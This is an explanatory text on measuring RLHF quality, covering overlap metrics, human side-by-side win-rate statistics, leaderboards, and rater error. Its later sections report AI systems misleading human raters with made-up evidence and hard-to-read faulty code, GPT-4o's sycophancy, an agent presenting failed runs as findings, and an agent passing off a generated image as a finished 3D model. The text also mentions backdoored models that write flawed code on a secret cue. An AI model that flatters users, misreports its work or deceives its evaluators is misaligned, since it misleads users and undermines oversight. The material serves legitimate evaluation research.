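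Reinforcement learning on BLEU is less clearly better than supervised fine-tuning. The first supervised column gives each model one pass through the data, with far fewer updates than GRPO. With the same number of updates, supervised fine-tuning beat training on BLEU for both Qwen models and tied with it for Llama. The benefit may therefore come mainly from good reference answers, which a model can also learn from through supervised fine-tuning.

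The choice of reference mattered as much in training as in evaluation. In a smaller experiment with the 7B model and 1,000 prompts, the average was 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's. The Gemini result was almost the same as the average before training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training.

Because the benchmarks used a language model as judge, the team also asked two people to compare 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models trained on BLEU and on the reward model. One judged the BLEU model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs. If that annotator called more than 5% of pairs ties, they preferred the BLEU model's answer less often than the other model's.

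Both annotators were co-authors, although they hadn't set up the test or seen any outputs beforehand. They both expressed a clear preference on only 63 pairs, and their kappa on those pairs was 0.34. The comparison suggests that the two models were of broadly similar quality, but it's too small and noisy to show that they were equal.

The model trained on BLEU did modestly better than the one trained on the reward model in an automatic check of factual claims. It scored 89.0 compared with 87.0 on one set of long-form questions and 54.2 compared with 50.5 on another, and the two models were level on a third set of shorter questions. Chang and colleagues did not report how quality changed as they optimised BLEU harder, so their results don't show where overoptimisation would begin.

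### German law exams

Word overlap can also track expert judgement when a task leaves little freedom in how to answer. For *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 15 exam-style cases in German law. For each case, three reviewers graded one solution by a person, one by a person working with AI and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Across the 45 solutions, the correlation with the average grade was 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.70 for BLEU, but only 0.32 for a metric that compares the overall meaning of two texts.

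If the scores and grades are normally distributed, a correlation of r corresponds to picking the better of two random texts with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.68 then gives 74%, and the 0.30 that Böhm and colleagues found for news summaries gives about 60%. Both studies used the average opinion of several people, which is easier to predict than one person's choice, so these percentages would be lower for single labels.

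The format of the exams probably explains most of the difference. A solution has to name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and state the result. Good answers therefore cite many of the same statutes and use the same technical terms, and a missing term often means a missing step in the argument. The solutions also varied widely in quality, from students' unaided work to answers by leading models, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

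The reviewers graded with a rubric based on the reference solution, so some correlation between their grades and overlap with the reference was inevitable. Longer solutions also tended to overlap more, and the correlation weakened but didn't disappear when Nagl and colleagues controlled for length. If the 45 solutions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE's correlation would run from about 0.48 to 0.81. The true uncertainty may be greater because each case supplied three solutions.

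ROUGE's ranking of the 12 language models in the study also had a rank correlation of 0.88 with an LLM judge's ranking. The metrics that Nagl and colleagues tested mostly matched the judge on the strong and weak models but differed on those in the middle. These metrics are therefore accurate enough to reject a weak model, but not to choose between similar checkpoints of the same policy.

### When overlap scores are informative

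The most important condition is that the references are better than the outputs. Overlap then measures progress towards a better answer, as it did when strong models wrote references for weaker chatbots. A developer tuning a small model can meet this condition by getting answers from a much stronger one, but not if the policy is already as good as any available source of references. RLHF can bring a policy to that point during a single run, so ROUGE can be useful at the start of training and uninformative by the end.

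ROUGE is also more useful when good answers have to share specific wording, such as statutes, names, figures or a required format, and when the references are about as long as the outputs. Even then, it is better suited to comparing an untrained model with a trained one than to choosing between two late checkpoints.

A developer can test these conditions by collecting human choices on a few hundred pairs of the policy's own outputs. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an agreement rate of 57% would be distinguishable from chance. ROUGE should also match the human choices more often than simply picking the longer output does, which it failed to do on the Reddit policy's summaries. Testing on the starting model's outputs isn't enough, because in the Reddit project that would have made ROUGE look moderately useful.

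A metric that fails this test can still detect a severe collapse. The most heavily overoptimised Reddit policy wrote misspelled rants that ended in pleas for help, a failure that ROUGE would have detected but the reward curve did not. In one example, the poster's own summary describes a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics, and the policy's version shares only the words "gymnastics" and "and" with it. Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.08, far below the 0.45 that the final 6.7B policy got for the post about the beach.

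## Human side-by-side evaluation: procedure and statistics

Of the four metrics, side-by-side evaluation is closest to what RLHF optimises, because raters make the same kind of choice as the labellers whose preference pairs trained the reward model. Raters judge the policy's new outputs directly, without relying on the reward model's predictions or on a reference text.

A win rate is an imperfect measure of the training goal because it ignores the KL penalty. It also measures that goal only if the raters follow the same instructions as the labellers did, which they don't if, for example, the labellers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post but the raters judge how pleasant it is to read.

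### Preparing the comparisons

Neither model should have trained on the evaluation prompts, and the developer shouldn't have used them to choose between checkpoints. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 of the held-out Reddit posts to select models, then left those posts out of the final evaluations.

The mix of prompts strongly affects the win rate. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the open-weight model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A test with equal numbers of both would give 75%, while one with only film questions would make the models look nearly equal. The prompts should therefore resemble what users will ask.

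Each model should answer each prompt once, with the sampling settings that users will get. Generating several answers and keeping the best would be a form of best-of-N sampling in which the developer chooses the answer.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which output. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows users the models' names only after they have voted. Hiding the names isn't always enough, because the text of an output can identify its model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that discards conversations in which users tried to make a model identify itself. Such conversations account for less than 4% of votes.

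The order of the two outputs should be random. If raters choose the left-hand output 56% of the time when both are equally good, a policy that always appears on the left will win 56% of its comparisons with an equal opponent. With random order, its expected win rate is 50%, although the bias still affects individual choices. In 2026, Arena noticed a bias towards the left-hand answer in a new type of comparison, which it creates by turning some ordinary chats with one model into contests between two. It now estimates this bias and corrects the scores for it.

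### Instructing and checking the raters

Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. They paid labellers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. New labellers went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

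The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretation of each. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

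Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and dismiss the least reliable people. Most batches also included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the posters' own. The win rate in these comparisons stayed roughly constant over time, giving no sign that the labellers' standards were drifting.

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries written by the 1.3B starting model, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the gap doesn't show that the labellers were more consistent than the researchers. When evaluations compared the models' summaries with the posters' own, labellers agreed both with researchers and with each other 73% of the time. Researchers who discussed the pairs reached about 95% agreement, although discussion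 can also make people conform.

Some pairs of summaries have no clear winner. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the Reddit data, each with 22 votes. The vote was 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on the other. In a third pair, about shopping for a wedding dress, one summary covered more of the post but misstated a detail, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

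Careless choices push a win rate towards 50%. Suppose careful raters would prefer the policy 65% of the time, but the actual raters accidentally pick the wrong output in 10% of comparisons. The measured win rate is then 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 62%. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students relabel a sample of Arena votes, checking the answers' facts with a search engine. The students gave GPT-4-Turbo win rates of 89% and 87% against Llama-2-13b, while Arena's users gave it a rate closer to 50%, at 81%.

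### How ties change the win rate

Suppose 400 comparisons produce 180 wins for the policy, 120 losses and 100 ties. The win rate depends on what the developer does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not winning | 45.0% | 40.1–49.9% |
| Count as half a win | 57.5% | 53.3–61.7% |
| Leave out | 60.0% | 54.5–65.5% |

The first method makes the better model look worse, unless the reader also knows that the opponent won only 30%. The other two give almost equally strong evidence that the policy is better, since both results are about 3.5 standard errors above 50%. They show advantages of different sizes, so a report should give the numbers of wins, losses and ties. Arena in effect counts a tie as half a win. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), it enters each tie as both a win and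 a loss, each with half the weight of a decisive vote.

Ties also affect agreement rates. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an LLM judge's choices with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 samples per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66 with ties included. When neither called a tie, the judge and the speakers agreed 88–93% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to matter. The Reddit project's agreement rates exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, so they aren't directly comparable with rates that include ties.

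### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

For n independent comparisons and a win rate of p, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 55% win rate over 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 50% to 60%. If the policy's true win rate is 55%, 400 comparisons have only about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes 50%.

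That chance is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of comparisons necessary is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Human comparisons take a lot of time. Chiang and colleagues' graduate students needed 3–5 minutes for each one. *DramaGrow* (2026), a study of LLM judges for multi-episode drama, reports 39.9 hours for 480 human judgements, or about five minutes each. At five minutes per comparison, the formula gives:

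| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 408 |
| 55% | 780 | 65 |
| 60% | 190 | 16 |
| 70% | 47 | 4 |

Halving a model's win-rate margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A few hundred comparisons are enough to show that RLHF has substantially improved a starting model, but rarely enough to choose between two late checkpoints.

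Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed large sets of human preferences for chat, images and code. Most model comparisons had small margins and needed far more judgements than researchers typically collect. An inconclusive result therefore often reflects too few comparisons and doesn't show that two models are equal. Lee also found that curated sets of prompts, which vary less, made differences easier to detect. However, such sets may represent real use less well.

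Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a false difference. Four checkpoints form six pairs. If all four were equally good and the six tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, offers Holm's method, among other corrections. For six tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

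### Several ratings of one prompt

These formulas assume independent comparisons. If five people judge the same pair of outputs, their choices aren't five independent tests of the models. The policy may have written an unusually good answer to that prompt, in which case all five will probably choose it. With m ratings per pair and a correlation of ρ between ratings of the same pair, n ratings are worth about:

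effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In *DramaGrow*, five raters judged each of 96 pairs, giving 480 ratings. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.56. Using this as a rough value for ρ, the 480 ratings are equivalent to about 150 independent comparisons. A 55% win rate would have a margin of error of 8 points instead of 4.5. Adding raters without adding pairs would never raise the effective number above about 170 (96/0.56).

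Collecting one rating on each of many prompts gives a more precise win rate than collecting many ratings on a few. Extra ratings help show which pairs are contested. In *DramaGrow*, all five votes agreed on 54 pairs, while on 22 pairs no choice received more than three votes. To get a correct interval from repeated ratings, an analyst can average the ratings for each prompt and treat every prompt as one observation.

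Votes can also be related because they come from the same person. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (another former name of Arena), describes a set of 140,000 Arena votes, about 30% of which followed an earlier vote in the same conversation. If only a few people supply all the ratings, the win rate reflects their tastes, however many prompts they see. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech models for Indian languages, found that rankings usually stabilized with 100–200 raters. With 200 raters, adding sentences beyond a certain point mainly narrowed the intervals and barely changed the ranking.

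### From pairs to a ranking

Win rates against a common opponent can help rank models that were never compared directly. In the Reddit project, the 1.3B policy won 61% of comparisons against the posters' summaries, and the larger supervised model won 43%. Their odds of winning were therefore 61/39 = 1.56 and 43/57 = 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of the policy beating the larger model are the ratio of these odds, about 2.07, so the policy should win about 67% of direct comparisons.

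With many models, the software gives each model one score and finds the set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula is the same as for a reward model, except that the scores belong to whole models instead of single outputs. Suppose people compare three models, with 100 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Actual wins for the first model | Wins that the fitted scores predict |
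|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 57 |
| B against C | 70 | 67 |
| A against C | 70 | 73 |

The best-fitting scores are 0.99 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C. No set of scores can match all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat C 78% of the time. The fit still predicts each model's total wins correctly. For example, A has 130 wins in both columns.

Arena (2026) listed 427 text models on 22 November, with 9.2 million votes. These models form 90,951 pairs, so each pair has only about 100 votes on average. The Bradley–Terry model can still rank the models because a vote on one pair also provides information about every other model that has faced either model in that pair.

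Arena's users type any prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

Arena chooses which models to pair, and an efficient choice can reduce the number of votes needed. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that favours the pairs whose results are most uncertain. In simulation, it needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The reduction was much smaller for the Bradley–Terry scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

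Arena's published scores use the same scale as chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The top two models on 22 November had 1,527 and 1,520 points. A 7-point lead implies a win rate of only 51%, and confirming it directly would take nearly 20,000 comparisons. The model in 15th place, with 1,493 points, should beat the leader about 45% of the time.

Because scores can be this close, Arena also publishes the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have, based on the 95% intervals. In the sample results for *Arena-Rank*, a free version of LMArena's ranking software, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 1,098 points and an interval of 1,082 to 1,114. Only the first-place model's interval was entirely above this one, so the preview's best rank was second. Four lower-ranked models had intervals that overlapped the preview's, so its worst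 rank among the ten models shown was sixth.

Rankings also depend on which models face each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling and a chain of comparisons linking every pair of models. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that the method was accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. Arena now gives less weight to each vote from a frequently sampled pair, which reduces the imbalance but widens the intervals because it can't supply missing votes.

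The Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates less accurately between closely related models, which matters for RLHF because a policy is closely related to its starting model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. If this factor applies to the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 55% would actually be about 57%. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order. Still, a developer who wants to know how much RLHF improved a model should compare the policy with its starting model directly rather than subtracting their leaderboard scores.

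### Separating length from preference

People may prefer an output partly because it is longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated this effect by fitting a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It gives each model a score, s, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and adds a term for length:

log-odds of preferring A = s_A − s_B + γ log(length_A / length_B)

The coefficient γ measures how strongly length affects the choice. Setting the last term to zero gives the win rate expected if both summaries had the same length. If a policy wins 70% of its comparisons with summaries that are 20% longer than its opponent's, and γ is 1.25, length adds 1.25 × log 1.2 = 0.23 to the log-odds. Subtracting this amount lowers the win rate from 70% to 65%.

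This correction took about 5 points off the Reddit policies' win rates. Labellers also rated single summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the 6.7B policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its starting model's summaries and 23% for the posters' own. The RLHF policies improved most on coverage of the post's important information, which is easier to achieve in a longer summary.

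Arena uses the same approach for chat. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for answer length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. With these terms included, the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one would beat the other when their answers match in length and formatting.

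The length correction can remove real quality as well as bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. The regression can't separate raters' preference for the extra length from their preference for the better reasoning. Reporting the win rate with and without the correction is safest. If the policy wins only without the correction, a developer can test the cause by having people compare outputs of equal length.

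### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies collect very large numbers of judgements, while others use panels of two or three people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes 31,250 human annotations of answers to open-ended questions, which either rate a single answer or compare two. Several people judged each item because the aim was to study how preferences vary when many answers are reasonable.

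*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) used a small panel of two evaluators from outside the research team. They compared answers from a multi-agent system and a single agent in random order, without knowing which was which. They agreed on 110 of 120 questions, and the multi-agent system won 76 of those, or 69.1%, with a 95% interval of 59.9% to 77.0%. Counting each of the ten disagreements as half a win, instead of leaving them out, gives a similar 67.5%. This is strong evidence that these two evaluators preferred the multi-agent system, but weaker evidence about what patients would prefer.

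*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) includes a study of only 30 pairs of creative texts, with each pair judged by one person on a five-level scale. If each judgment were a simple choice between two outputs, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. A sample this small can reveal only a large difference.

Researchers also use human comparisons to check automatic evaluation. The health study and *Who Pays More for Safety?* both used about 100 per evaluator to test whether LLM judges agreed with people.

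## What human raters get wrong

Side-by-side evaluation shows which output people prefer, but people can prefer an output that is wrong. This is less of a risk with short summaries, because a rater can check the summary against the original post. It is more of a risk when raters don't have time to check the output properly, as with an answer about a long document or a program that fails only on unusual inputs. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of raters' preferences more precise without correcting their mistakes.

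### Approval and correctness

Wen and colleagues checked human judgements against ground truth on two tasks. The first used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. For each question, the team kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

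The team tuned 7B models with PPO. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

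The raters were 35 native English speakers for question answering and 10 computing or engineering students for programming. For each dataset, they judged both models' outputs on 250 questions without knowing which model produced which. They had 3 minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, or 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

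| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters' approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up judging more than half of the answers incorrectly. Since the model was right about half the time, the raters must have approved its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

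Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the run, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase. The raters didn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes for both question-answering models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the policy's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

The raters' comments suggest that the starting model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant quotations or an argument that switched sides halfway through, whereas the policy stuck to one answer and supported it with more convincing made-up evidence. In one case, it made up figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

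The policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on testing. One program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but it passed all four of its rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct. It would have passed four randomly chosen APPS tests only about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴), so the rater's tests were evidently much easier than most of those in APPS.

As a control, the team trained models with true correctness as the reward. On 160 of the questions, correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

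### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering runs. The software cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. Neither reward model was given the passage during training, so its scores could not reflect whether an answer was correct. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the main way left for it to score higher was to write a more plausible argument.

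The models also chose the same letter suspiciously often. The starting model published with the code chose B 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the experiment with the Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored only the shortened passages, the policy's accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on having the full passages. But even with the shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the prompting must have made some difference too.

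The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it can't show whether the improved policy would still mislead people when it was wrong.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that popular RL software often truncates inputs, and that many companies with fewer resources than the leading labs may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their description of the result as unintended deception, but accept that what counts as such is debatable.

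The programming result looks more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, and its 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

The experiment is still good evidence about raters, because real people accepted more of the wrong outputs, regardless of why the policy wrote them. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy, because a policy that can raise its reward by being right may do that instead.

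### Confidence, length and flattery

People who can't fully check an answer rely on shortcuts, such as how confident it sounds. Wen and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human feedback is not gold standard*, 2023), long-winded or flattering. They also cite a model whose answers became longer and worse when it was trained on a reward learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

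These shortcuts often work until training exploits them. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the hesitant ones. A rater who approves only the confident answers judges 70% of all answers correctly. If RLHF then makes every answer sound confident without making more of them correct, the same rater approves everything. Approval doubles from 50% to 100%, but the share of correct verdicts drops to 60% because a confident tone no longer helps the rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

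This is also why checking the raters before training can be misleading. In this example, the rater would have seemed fairly reliable to a developer who tested them on the starting model's answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User preferences misled OpenAI in a similar way when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

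In testing, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's user tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

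The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI used similar feedback in training the model and then in deciding whether to approve it. If users tend to reward agreement, both stages will share that bias, and the test is unlikely to reveal it.

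A rating also captures only how an answer seems at the time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice to quit their job might regret the advice six months later, but the rating will still be in the data.

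This case is stronger than Wen's experiment in one respect, because it happened in a widely used product. But OpenAI published no figures from the user tests and changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The case may also be less relevant to hired labellers, as Chandna and colleagues stress that user feedback differs importantly from annotators' feedback. One likely reason is that users often ask about their own lives and plans, which gives a model more opportunities to flatter them.

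OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### When raters disagree

Many prompts, unlike those discussed so far, have no right answer, so raters who disagree may simply want different things.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and had to choose one argument every time. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.118.

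As with the Reddit labels, the average doesn't show whether every pair splits people 67 to 33 or a few pairs are unanimous and the rest evenly divided. The study collected about 58 votes per pair, which is enough to tell a typical 67–33 split from an even one. With one vote per pair, as in many RLHF datasets, the two situations look the same.

Even a clear 67–33 split has two possible explanations. Two thirds of people may consistently prefer the first argument and one third the second, in which case the disagreement reflects what people want. Or everyone may lean slightly towards the first argument and pick the second a third of the time by chance, in which case the disagreement is noise. Two people would agree 56% of the time in both cases, but a developer can tell the two cases apart by showing people the same pair again some weeks later. In the first case, they'll nearly always repeat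 their choice, while in the second they'll repeat it only 56% of the time.

RLHF tends to hide this information, because a small β magnifies small differences in score. A 67–33 split in preferences corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.7. But if the two outputs start out equally likely, the ideal policy at β = 0.05 makes the majority's favourite over a million times as likely as the other, so it will almost never write the output that a third of people preferred.

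An average win rate can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose a policy wins 70% of comparisons with its starting model among experienced programmers but only 40% among beginners. With equal numbers of each, the win rate is 55%, and the policy looks like a modest improvement for everyone. If four fifths of the real users are beginners, the win rate would be 46%, and the policy would lose to its starting model. Reporting results by group would reveal this, although each group would need enough comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

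Win rates also don't measure how bad the losses are. A policy that gives slightly better answers to 95 of 100 medical questions and dangerous answers to the other 5 could win 95% of its comparisons. For such prompts, it makes sense to report the number of serious errors separately.

### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect far more votes than any private evaluation, but the voters are untrained. Wen and colleagues note that anonymous users may spend only about a minute on a vote, while companies use the resulting ratings to train, evaluate and advertise their models. In their Arena-reward run, training a model on such votes made raters accept more wrong answers. The objections to the training setup apply here too, so the result shows a possible problem with the votes, but not how large it usually is.

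Arena's corrections for length and formatting, and its filter for conversations that reveal a model's identity, don't check whether the answers are true.

Selection can distort a leaderboard even if every voter is careful. A developer who enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result will get an inflated score. With 1,000 votes on each version and opponents of similar strength, that score will be about 17 points too high on average, more than twice the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

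Fresh votes would remove this advantage. But if a version really does suit Arena's voters better than it suits other people, it would keep winning on Arena, and its score could still overstate how useful it is elsewhere.

### Grading against a standard

A side-by-side evaluation always produces a winner, even if both outputs are unusable. Experts can instead grade each output against the standard they would apply to a colleague's work.

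In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. In the hand grading, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

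*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October round with earlier models. Its percentages are the share of a task's requirements that the output met, not win rates. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and the unmet requirements may be the hardest.

Some of those mistakes would be easy to miss in a quick comparison. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which might have interested someone who read only the write-up.

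Expert grading also has weaknesses. Epoch's standard reflects one organisation's work and tastes, and the number of tasks is small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11. With so few tasks, large differences on two or three could produce a 17-point gap in the average. The November result is good evidence that the two models differ on Epoch's work, but weaker evidence that one is better at office work in general.

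Other tests cover a broader range of tasks. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes one in which OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to design tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts then graded work by people and by AI without knowing which was which. Blind grading reduces prejudice for or against AI, but using experts costs far more than asking users to vote.

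### More time, experts and better checks

A QuALITY passage has perhaps 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it. More time should help on this task, since the people who established the right answers had no limit, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Allowing 15 minutes per output instead of three would increase the time needed to judge 500 outputs from 25 hours to 125.

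Expertise alone doesn't make raters accurate. The programmers in Wen's study had Python experience, and the team trained them and removed careless raters, but 45.7% of their verdicts on the policy's programs were still wrong. Experts seem most useful when they know what a good result looks like and have time to inspect it.

Asking separate questions about accuracy and style helps a developer see why an output won. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons overall might win 70% on style but only 48% on accuracy, a possible problem that a developer could miss by looking only at the overall figure. But separating the questions doesn't make people better at answering them. Wen's raters were asked only whether the output was correct, and the policy still misled them.

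Tools help if they test something that is hard to fake. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a Center for AI Safety report on AI agents doing freelance projects, describes how GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. A rater who saw only the pictures might well have preferred the fake.

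The programming raters could run the code, but they tried only a few simple inputs. Software that generates many varied tests would probably have caught more of the errors. Wen and colleagues list other ways to help raters, such as splitting a problem into parts, having a model criticise the output or having two models debate it. They note that researchers had rarely tested these methods on errors that mislead people.

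Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when given a secret cue, then detected its bad outputs almost perfectly from its internal activations. When Wen's team tried a similar detector on their own programming policy, it did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading outputs that arise during RLHF.

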